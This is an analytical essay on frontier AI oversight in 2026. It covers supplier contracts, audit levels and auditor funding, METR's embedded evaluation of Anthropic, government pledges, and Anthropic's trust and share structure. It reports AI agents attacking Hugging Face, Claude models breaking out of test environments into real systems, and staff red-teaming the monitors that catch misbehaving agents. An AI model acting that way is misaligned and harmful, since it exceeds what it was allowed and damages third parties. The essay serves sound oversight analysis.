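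But the suppliers have large conflicts of interest. Amazon, Google and Broadcom want to sell more computing, and Amazon and Google also gain when Anthropic's shares rise, so they may overlook a danger that a strict inspector would report. A supplier whose own models compete with the developer's could instead invent a safety concern to slow the developer down or get a better price, which is a form of hold-up. A supplier could therefore be too lenient one year and too strict the next, even if the danger from its customer's models hadn't changed.

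Giving suppliers more information to judge safety would make the second problem worse. Cloud companies already see confidential finances and, in some partnerships, details of how their partners build models. To check for dangerous abilities, they would also need test results and perhaps early versions of a model. A supplier that competes with the developer could use this information to improve its own models.

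Cutting off a developer's computing is also a crude penalty. It would interrupt service to ordinary customers, including hospitals and banks, and might stop the safety research needed to fix the problem. A supplier would hesitate to do this except in an emergency, and the developer knows it. A narrower right, such as the right to stop one training run while the developer continues to serve customers, would be a more believable threat.

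The parties could also have an independent evaluator decide whether a model had failed an agreed test, which would prevent the supplier from inventing a concern. If it had, the supplier would have to suspend the training run for a fixed time. The evaluator or a public official would also need to approve any change to the clause, so that the supplier could not trade it away.

Such a clause could also make a pause cheaper. One cloud company noted in an internal document obtained by the FTC that it could resell or use the capacity it built if its AI partner ran out of money. A supplier could do the same during a safety pause and credit the developer with the proceeds. In the earlier example, if the supplier rented out the idle capacity for 80% of its usual price, the developer would recover $4 billion and the pause would cost it $5 billion instead of $9 billion. However, the customer most eager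 to rent those chips may be a rival that has not paused. The contract could bar the supplier from renting them to anyone training a frontier model, but the remaining customers would probably pay less.

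## Embedded evaluators and mandatory audits (2026)

An independent evaluator could stop a supplier from inventing a safety concern, but only if the developer lets the evaluator see enough to judge for itself. In 2026 the largest developers promised outsiders much more access. Most of these promises were voluntary, and the developers usually chose which outsiders to let in. Several promises came after the developers' own models had broken into real companies' computers during tests.

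### What an audit would check

Brundage and colleagues had published a detailed plan for this kind of access in January 2026. One of their main worries is what they call an abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company and readers apply the finding to the whole company. An auditor might approve the main chatbot while a riskier internal tool runs with broader permissions. The developer might relax a filter a week after the audit. Or it might protect its public service well but leave the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) exposed, so that a thief could run the stolen model without the safeguards the auditor had approved.

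They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Hardware matters because a large unexplained use of computing may be an undisclosed training run. How much an auditor could detect depends on the level of the audit. The costs below are the paper's rough estimates.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can use | What it could still miss | Cost |
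|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off, and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Samples of training logs, safety documents, past incidents, and interviews across the company | Problems in systems it did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
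| 3 | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and relevant decisions, with continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several separate audit teams | Methods of evasion that the designers of the checks had never thought of | Several million dollars a year |

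At the first level, an auditor might report that it tested a system for three weeks and found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second level, it could report that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for every frontier developer and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

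The leading developers can easily afford these audits. A $1 million audit costs less than Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX for an hour of computing. But evaluators are in short supply, and the paper estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI.

The paper also proposes that the contract between auditor and developer specify what the auditor may examine, how it must store the information, and when its access can expand or end. An independent mediator should settle disputes quickly. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. For example, if a developer won't hand over its records for a week of training, the auditor can't force it to, but can report that it must assume the safeguards were off that week. This gives the developer a reason to share the records even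 though no court is involved.

Auditors would handle the most sensitive material on the company's premises or on devices it monitors, but would run their tests where the company cannot watch. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and would lapse if any of them changed materially. There is not yet an agreed threshold for a material change.

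A more basic gap is the lack of generally accepted, detailed criteria for auditing a frontier developer. Without them, an auditor may mostly check whether a company follows its own policy, and a company with a lax policy can pass easily.

### Who pays the auditor

Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to own no shares directly in the company they audit, and audit firms to keep consulting separate from auditing. People moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before working on the other side. These rules are hard to apply because the field is small, and many people who understand frontier models used to work for a developer and still own its shares. The paper's compromise is to let people who recently worked for a developer handle narrow technical questions under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

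Audit firms are also supposed to avoid depending on a single client. In other industries, the usual warning sign is a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and there are barely that many frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also work for non-frontier companies.

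In December 2025, eight organisations, including METR, RAND and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum, which recommends baseline standards for agreements between evaluators and developers. The first standard, AEF-1, bars payment that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It also leaves the evaluator free to choose its methods and decide what counts as passing. A common standard makes it harder for a developer to play evaluators off against each other by presenting an ordinary request as one group's peculiar demand, but the developer can still hire an evaluator that doesn't follow the standard.

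An auditor paid a fixed fee can still be tempted to please the client. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $100,000 a year from a developer and expects five more years of work. A critical report that ended the relationship would cost the auditor $500,000 in future profit, even though the fee for that report was guaranteed.

The best evidence on how to weaken this temptation comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half continued to hire their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent technicians to repeat some measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors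 more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust in the air), when 59% did. Auditors hired and paid under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. In response, the plants they audited cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, a modest average reduction that came mainly from the worst polluters.

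The plants received the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without the central pool or the repeated measurements. Measurements were also fairly easy to repeat, because a technician could return to the same chimney with a similar instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit. Evaluators of AI have no agreed instrument. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quoted Stanford researcher Anka Reuel as saying that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Two honest evaluators could reach different results because one was better at drawing out a model's abilities.

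Random assignment would also work less well with only a handful of evaluators. If only two groups can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, a random draw might give the job to a group that cannot. Gujarat's plants also had reason to worry about an honest report, because a state regulator would read it and could punish them. An honest report on an AI developer has less effect if nobody has the power to act on it. Still, the central pool and the repeated checks could carry over fairly directly. A second team could rerun a sample of the first team's tests on the same version of the model.

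Several proposals would separate paying for an evaluation from choosing the evaluator. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposed that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. If six developers each needed $5 million of auditing a year and had combined revenue of $150 billion, a 0.02% levy on revenue would cover the cost. But the Forum is the developers' own industry body. If it also decided who received the money, an evaluator would no longer depend on one developer but might still hesitate to offend the developers as a group. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) accordingly treats collecting and distributing the money as separate problems.

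Insurers, rather than developers, could pay the auditors. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, so it wants an accurate report. But if the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer loses the same amount in a $2 billion accident as in a $200 billion one, so it has little reason to pay for research into the worst cases. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any particular way to pay auditors, but they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, before the industry grew used to developers paying their own auditors.

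### What outsiders reviewed in 2026

METR came closest to auditing several developers at once. From mid-February to mid-March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, so it could assess the risk of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside the companies. METR (2026) wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies could choose which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over the report. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

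Anthropic's February risk report assessed the danger that Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, could lead to catastrophe by automating AI research. In May, METR found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about use of the model, which METR thought provided little evidence because of the sample size, the wording and people's poor record of answering such questions accurately.

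METR released two versions of this review, the original and one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) also promised another update if Anthropic's final text differed in ways that affected METR's opinion. Readers could therefore see what the company had changed in response to criticism, which they usually can't when a developer settles a reviewer's objections before publication. The review was expected to improve the report, but it did not give METR or anyone else a right to restrict the model.

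After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, investigated as outsiders. METR published its account of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration on 26 August. A month earlier, it had outlined the access such an investigation might need, which Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* summarised as reading transcripts, interviewing staff and studying the training that might have encouraged the behaviour. METR's *Featured Research* lists the investigation as a partnership, for which METR takes no payment.

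Investigators need the developer's cooperation for nearly all of this, since the transcripts are on its servers and the witnesses work for it. METR had to ask OpenAI to cooperate, whereas an aviation accident investigator can normally demand the flight recorder. OpenAI had strong reasons to agree in August, when its reputation was suffering. A developer would have less reason to agree after an incident that nobody outside the company had noticed.

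Outsiders also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring, which had not been running on the tests that led to the attack. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. By March, Anthropic had let one METR employee spend three weeks on a similar exercise against part of its own monitoring. Both exercises found new weaknesses, though they were small efforts by either company's standards.

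### Who answers for a badly configured test?

Testing caused some of the year's worst incidents. On 30 July Anthropic reported that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed off. Anthropic paused its external cyber testing and announced on 31 August that it had resumed it with new controls, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026).

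When an outside firm runs such a test, the developer supplies the model, often with some safeguards removed, and the firm may set up the network around it. After an attack, the developer can argue that the model would have been harmless in a properly sealed environment, and the firm can argue that nobody warned it how capable the model was. The company whose computers were attacked has no contract with either of them.

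Making the testing firm pay for all the damage may not prevent another breach, even if it seems fair because the firm's settings caused the first one. Suppose each series of tests has a 1% chance of a breach that would cost victims $10 million, and a $20,000 check of the network would remove the danger. The check is worthwhile because it prevents an expected loss of $100,000. But a small firm with $1 million to lose faces an expected loss of just $10,000, so it saves money by skipping the check. A large developer that had to pay victims in full would insist on the check.

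The developer should therefore remain responsible to the victims, even if it can recover some of the money from a careless contractor. The contract could also require the contractor to carry insurance, specify who checks the network before each test, and let either side stop the test at once. It should settle who warns the victims, because each side may prefer to wait for the other. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists four areas that an evaluator's agreement should cover: access, security, independence and legal protections.

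The opposite rule, under which the developer pays for all damage even when the contractor is at fault, would protect victims but give the contractor less reason to be careful. Unlimited liability would also lead some nonprofits to stop running the most dangerous tests. Making the contractor pay a limited amount, large enough to encourage care but small enough to insure, would probably work better than either extreme.

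METR is investigating Anthropic's incidents as well. It is well qualified, but it also tests Anthropic's models and depends on the company for access to them. An airline's regular inspectors would not normally lead the investigation of its crash. There are too few qualified people in AI to keep testing and investigation entirely separate, so it matters even more that the investigator can publish freely.

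### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly promised to do the same. Outside testers usually see a nearly finished model for a few weeks, while embedded evaluators could watch the company train it, talk to the people responsible, and learn about decisions that never appear in a product.

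*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* acknowledges that no contract can list everything an embedded evaluator may need to see. The developer therefore decides whether to give access to anything unlisted, unless the parties agree otherwise. The paper also warns that developers can damage an evaluator's independence by controlling its notes and records, and recommends rotating evaluators so that they do not grow too close to their hosts. But a new evaluator may need months to understand a company's systems.

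Anthropic drew controversy by naming the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work, and Anthropic will pay for it directly. According to Tom's Guide, the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture could lose far more from a damaged partnership than it earns from the evaluation, so keeping the fee independent of the results would not remove the conflict of interest.

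The agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, is much stronger. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. In 2025, by comparison, OpenAI's lawyers had to approve METR's entire report on an OpenAI model.

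These terms followed hard bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose the limits of their access. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

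METR had more bargaining power than most evaluators. It had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it did not need Anthropic's money. Anthropic had also publicly promised embedded evaluators and was about to list its shares, so it would have been awkward for the company if METR had withdrawn and explained why.

Other evaluators have weaker rights under a three-tier system that Anthropic is developing. In the lowest tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that METR is so far the only evaluator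 in the top tier.

Anthropic may have good reason to start SecureBio at the lowest tier, since details about biological weapons are dangerous in themselves. But Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review, which gives SecureBio a reason to avoid annoying Anthropic until then. A fixed date for promotion, or written criteria that a third party could apply, would weaken that incentive.

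Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture (its internal design). The exclusion of architecture could matter for safety. If a developer adopted a design that did more of its reasoning in a form people cannot read, monitoring based on the model's written reasoning would become less reliable. METR might notice the weaker monitoring but be unable to inspect the design responsible. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* described the limit on publication as covering only certain details of the architecture, so METR may at least be able to discuss the subject in general terms.

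Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But a bank cannot choose its supervisor or remove the examiners, and supervisors can order it to change its practices. Anthropic, by contrast, invited METR. Reuters' account of the terms includes no minimum period of access and no rule on who can remove an evaluator or why. If Anthropic can end an evaluator's access, it can prevent later reports, which weakens its promise not to veto them.

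Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reported that evaluators must be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in it and receiving no funding from it. Faculty, which Anthropic pays, would not meet the funding condition. METR meets it, apart from the free access and tokens it accepts from developers.

On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had chosen both subjects and written the arguments that METR checked. A review of a subject that METR picks and Anthropic would rather not discuss will be a harder test of the new terms.

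OpenAI has disclosed less. In October it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and promised details in the coming weeks, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had just dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed this description.

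Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they show that an evaluator with the right to interview anyone may still learn little if staff are afraid of losing their jobs. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on risk. OpenAI could go further by listing in its contracts what staff may always tell an evaluator and promising not to discipline anyone for sharing it. Including the promise in employment contracts as well would protect staff further, because they could then enforce it themselves.

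### The White House accord, state bills and the European code

On 29 September 2026, President Trump presented an accord signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. The companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and NPR interpreted it as a sign that the government would not regulate for now.

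Because of the word "or", a company could satisfy the pledge by hiring an evaluator to test one model for one kind of risk, without letting an auditor examine how the company decides on releases. CNBC pointed out that the accord also left open how to fund the evaluators and auditors, how much they can see and whom they report to. A company that ignored an unfavourable report might be embarrassed, but departing from the accord would not break the law.

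The European Union puts more pressure on developers through its code of practice for general-purpose AI, although signing the code is voluntary too. Signatories must have their models evaluated by qualified independent outsiders, including after release, to the extent that they can find them. In return, regulators presume that signatories comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that does not sign must show its compliance another way. When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

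The exception for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator is understandable while there are so few, but it gives developers a reason not to look very hard and weakens the duty when evaluators are scarce. Developers must document the external evaluations in a report on the model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. That report goes to the EU's AI Office, where an official neither employed nor chosen by the developer can compare the evaluator's findings with what the developer did next.

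| | Who chooses the outsider | Who pays | Who reads the findings | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | Not settled | Not settled | No legal penalty under the accord |
| EU code | The company, if it can find someone qualified | Normally the company | The EU's AI Office, through the model report | The European Commission can demand changes or impose fines if the developer breaks the AI Act |
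| Anthropic's terms for METR | Anthropic | METR's donors | The public, after narrow redactions | Anthropic decides |
| Gujarat experiment | The researchers, at random | A central pool | The state regulator | The regulator could punish the plant |

None of the AI arrangements in the table has a method of choosing the auditor that comes close to Gujarat's. Anthropic's terms for METR are the best on payment and publication, while the EU code is the only arrangement with a public authority that can act on the result.

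California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed a different reward for submitting to outside checks. The bill would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or property damage. That defence would give developers a strong financial reason to cooperate with certifiers. But if developers can choose among several certifiers, the certifiers may compete by being lenient, and a victim could lose a lawsuit because of a certificate that should never have been issued. The attorney general would have to check the certifiers' work, much as the technicians in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements.

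Another California bill introduced that year, AB 1405, would have required people who audit AI under state law to enrol with a state agency, and given the public a way to report misconduct by auditors. Such a register would not require developers to be audited, but it would make it harder for an auditor to hide a history of careless work.

Governments can also require audits when they buy AI systems. Brundage and colleagues recommend this, with the strictest rules for areas such as health and defence. A developer that failed an audit would lose the sale, and the agency would not have to prove in court that the model was dangerous.

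## Anthropic's trust, its investors and its stock-market listing (2021 to 2026)

If METR finds a danger at Anthropic, Anthropic's board of directors makes the final decision about what to do, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. The trust could therefore do more for safety than any evaluator, as long as its trustees are willing to use their power and nobody can easily take it from them.

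### The design of 2023

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and set up the company the next year. They made it a public benefit corporation but later decided that this was not enough. Anthropic explained that the legal form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone besides stockholders. If investors elected the whole board, a director could lose their seat for delaying a profitable model but would probably keep it after releasing a risky one early.

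The trustees, rather than the other shareholders, elect some of Anthropic's directors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, which at first let them elect one of the five directors. That number would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. The three writers advised Anthropic on the trust's design, so they know the terms well but are not neutral.

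This is contingent control of the kind Aghion and Bolton studied, with triggers that a court could easily verify. Venture investors usually gain control if a company does badly, but Anthropic's stockholders would lose it as the company grew older and raised more money. The gradual transfer kept stockholders in charge of the board while their investment was at its riskiest. The transfer did not depend on how dangerous the models were, so Anthropic could have built a dangerous model before the trust had its board majority.

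The trust is a purpose trust, so its five trustees serve a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. That purpose includes profit, because the trustees must use their powers to make sure the company combines its pursuit of profit with its mission. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, may consider only the mission when they decide a safety question. If Anthropic's directors released a slightly risky model because a delay would have ruined the company, a trustee could properly decline to replace them.

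A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can complain if the trustees neglect their job, so Delaware law lets the trust agreement name someone else to enforce it. Anthropic's agreement named the company and groups of stockholders who had held enough of its shares for long enough. It did not name anyone to act for the people a dangerous model might harm.

Anthropic chose the first trustees, and since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. They serve one-year terms, so they can drop a colleague quickly. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments but do not need their agreement. This protects the trustees against what happened at Ben & Jerry's, where new eligibility rules forced out the independent directors. The trustees can also ask Anthropic for any information or resources they reasonably need. Anthropic may refuse, for example, to protect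 customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

Neil "Buddy" Shah, a leader in global health, chairs the trust. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined it. The economist Ben Bernanke is also a trustee. When he was appointed, Anthropic described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported the latest appointment in October. thezvi complained that the trust still looked like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The trustees' main job is to choose directors, which takes good judgement of people more than technical skill, but they need some technical skill to notice when those directors have made a dangerous mistake.

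Anthropic must also tell the trust in advance about certain major actions. According to loops, these include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else and the transfer of most of the company's shares. The trustees cannot veto such a deal. To stop it, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them in time, so two months' notice would help the trustees far more than two days'.

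### Who could change the trust

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make major changes to the trust or its rights:

| Who has to agree | When they can do it |
|---|---|
| The trustees and the stockholders | At any time |
| The trustees and the directors | Only until the trust gains the power to elect a majority of the board |
| A large enough majority of stockholders, without the trustees | At any time, but the required majority grows over the years |

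The time limit on the second method makes sense because once the trustees choose most of the directors, requiring the directors' consent no longer does much to check the trustees. The two groups could agree to extend the trust's powers without asking any stockholder.

The third method could make the trust powerless. Morley and colleagues gave no percentages for it, and the effect of any voting threshold depends on who holds the votes. If abolishing the trust took 75% of stockholder votes, for example, five investment firms that together held 80% could do it without anyone else's agreement. If the founders instead held 30%, they could block it. Amazon's and Google's large holdings would not count towards these percentages if they carried no votes.

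The trust agreement stayed private for three years, so people who wanted to judge the trust had to rely on summaries and on the company's charter. Loops looked for an override in the September 2026 charter and found none. That charter let Anthropic convert the Class T share into an ordinary one only if the trust consented and several classes of stockholders approved the change by a supermajority. Loops presumed that the trust agreement let a large majority of stockholders dissolve the trust. There was also an unpublished voting agreement, which loops thought might require the trust to appoint particular kinds of directors.

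Anthropic's lawyers had defended the override when they first described the trust. They called it "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders from the trustees, and said the required majority would grow because a company with more powerful technology needs a firmer commitment. They also called the arrangement a modest experiment. A failsafe is reasonable, since five people who choose their own successors can make bad decisions and no voter can dismiss them. But the trust matters most when the trustees want something that would cost stockholders a lot of money, such as a long pause, and that is when stockholders are most likely to unite against them.

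### A board with an empty seat

By October 2026 the board had grown to seven seats. Common stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and preferred investors elected Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital. The trust had the other four seats. Three of them went to Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Anthropic did not say who had elected Liddell, but loops worked out by elimination that it was the trust.

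With one seat empty, the trust had elected three of the six directors and stockholders had elected the other three. If they split evenly, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the deciding vote, provided that he was a director and had no conflict of interest. He could therefore have settled the matter if the trust's three directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had wanted to release it. For at least four months, the trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, but the directors it had elected could not outvote the others.

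The trustees could have filled the seat at any time, so they probably did not expect a close vote. An empty seat does little harm while the directors agree. But when OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, the crisis lasted less than five days, which is too little time to recruit a suitable director.

NDTV Profit pointed out that even with all four seats filled, the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself. It can only elect directors who are willing to do so and remove those who are not.

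### What the trust could do about a weaker safety policy

Anthropic's safety policies are voluntary, so the company can rewrite them without asking a counterparty. If its managers wanted to drop a promise to stop training a model when safeguards fall behind, none of the powers that Morley and colleagues describe would let the trustees veto the change. The trustees might not receive notice of it either, since a new policy is unlike the transfers of models and shares that loops gives as examples. But they could use their right to information to ask for the draft and the reasons for it.

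If the trustees disagreed, they could try to persuade the directors and then threaten to replace them. But removing four directors of a company worth more than $1 trillion would alarm its customers, staff and stockholders, so the trustees are unlikely to do it over a few paragraphs in a policy. Managers who know this can weaken a policy in small steps, each too minor to justify removing directors. OpenAI's safety committee can use its power more easily, because it can halt one release without affecting anything else.

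The trustees could make their threat easier to use by carrying it out gradually. They might decline to re-elect one director when that director's term ends, or fill an empty seat with someone who wants the old policy back. They could also give their directors written expectations, for example that they not weaken the rules on pauses without an outside review. A director who ignored these expectations would at least know how the trustees might respond.

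### The charter of October 2026

For the listing, Anthropic reorganised its shares into five classes:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on money | What ends or changes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, up to 49.9% of the total on general matters | Full | Does not convert |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
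| T | The trust | Elects and removes the trust's directors, who are a majority of the board | None | Has its own rules for amendment |
| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC | 50.1% on general matters and the other board seats | None | Ends after too few founders remain |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None | Lost if the holder joins a rival; expires when Class F does |

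Class T carried a very small financial claim in 2023 and now carries none. The larger change for investors is that, since the listing, the founders' 50.1% has been enough to decide all three seats that the trust does not fill. Before the listing, preferred investors could choose one of those three directors without the founders' agreement.

The Tech Portal counts four of the board's seven directors as the trust's, but thezvi noted that one of the four seats is "trickier" than the others. If another body had to agree to the trust's fourth choice, the trustees could freely fill only three seats and would need that body's cooperation to have a majority.

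Class E is the most unusual of the five stock classes because, according to thezvi, an employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Employees who have given away their shares gain less when Anthropic rushes a release, so they may be better judges of its mission. Rijo reported that employees who join a competitor lose their Class E stock. Two charities that own Anthropic shares have signed irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote those shares, which gives him somewhat more influence than his own holding would.

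### How the founders' share works

The founders' share, Class F, was a late addition. Anthropic published seven drafts of its filing, which a lawyer compared in The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). In the first draft, there was no Class F and the trust was the main means of control. A later draft added a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes. The public first learned details of Founder LLC in September, about two months before the listing.

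*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the structure with arrangements at the two men's companies and at the New York Times. Founders more often keep control through shares that carry both extra votes and a claim on money. If founders own one billion shares with ten votes each and the public owns nine billion with one vote each, the founders have 10 billion of the 19 billion votes, or about 53%. If the company then sells another two billion shares to the public, the founders' share of the votes falls to about 48% and they lose their majority.

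Class F avoids this because its number of votes adjusts. If Class A has 10 billion votes, the single Class F share has about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic sells two billion more Class A shares, the Class F share has about 12.05 billion. Class F keeps 50.1% of the vote no matter how much money Anthropic raises or how many shares the founders sell.

Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the share. A majority normally decides, and Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* observed that four people can therefore control the outcome of a stockholder vote. Dario Amodei cannot control it alone. Benjamin Mann, often described as a co-founder, is not a member of Founder LLC and has no vote on the share.

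If no majority of founders agrees, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, subject to a quorum, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Suppose one founder has left, the other six are split three against three, and 60% of the Class A votes favour a proposal. The Class F votes also split 60 to 40, and the proposal passes. The other stockholders have in effect decided the outcome, although the founders can still vote their own Class A shares.

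This gives a minority of founders an unexpected tactic. Three founders out of six who agree with the public do not need to persuade a fourth, because the public breaks the tie in their favour. If all seven vote, the three would lose. The Legal 500 praised the rule and said it had not thought of letting the public break a founders' tie.

### When the founders leave

Class F has no expiry date, but it can end if founders leave. According to Libnanews, the process begins when there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. After another 450 days, Anthropic takes back the share without payment. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement. The Libnanews report relied on the final prospectus but reads like a rough translation, so the details are less certain than the broad outline.

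As the number of eligible founders falls, fewer people are needed to control the Class F share. Four of the seven founders can control it at the start, but two are enough if only three remain. If only one eligible founder remained, that person might control 50.1% of the votes for up to about 18 months, until the 540 days ran out. A rule that ended Class F once fewer than four founders remained would have avoided most of this concentration, but the founders would have lost control sooner.

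When Class F ends, the trust keeps its right to appoint most of the board, and Class A stockholders elect the rest. Reuters reported that the directors will also divide into three groups of similar size, with one group up for election each year. While the trust exists, someone who bought every Class A share could elect only a minority of the board. If the trust had also ended, this schedule would slow down a hostile buyer, who would probably need two annual elections to win four of the seven seats.

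Anthropic also planned for the loss of the Class T stock. If someone who does not share the mission acquired it, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This protection would be much weaker than the trust, because the directors could decide how much weight to give that purpose.

### Can founders and employees override the trust?

Thezvi reads the October filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees join them. The purpose of the 2023 failsafe was to protect stockholders in general from bad trustees. On this reading, it would instead let the people who run and staff the company remove the body that is supposed to check them.

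The claim is plausible. Morley and colleagues confirm that stockholders could override the trustees under the original design. Class E gives employees votes on a few special matters, and changing the trust could easily be one of them. Anthropic said it had planned for Class T going away to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". But only thezvi's account identifies founders and employees as the group that can do it. Loops' finding that the trust had to consent to any conversion of Class T does not contradict the claim, because it concerns an earlier charter and a different procedure.

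The agreements that govern the trust and the founders' company are exhibits 99.1 and 99.2 to the October filing, and any dispute about an override would begin with their wording. The most important terms would be the size of the required majority and which classes of stock can vote. Suppose an override needs 80% of all votes, Class F counts for its usual 50.1%, and the founders personally hold a fifth of the Class A votes, which brings them to about 60%. They would then need half of the remaining Class A votes to reach 80%. If Class E also voted, employees could supply some of the missing votes, and the founders would need support from fewer investors.

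In the same example, investors could not override the trust without the founders, because the investors together hold less than half of the votes. Class F would therefore make the trust safer from investors, even if it made the trust more vulnerable to the founders. It would have neither effect if it did not count in a vote to override the trust.

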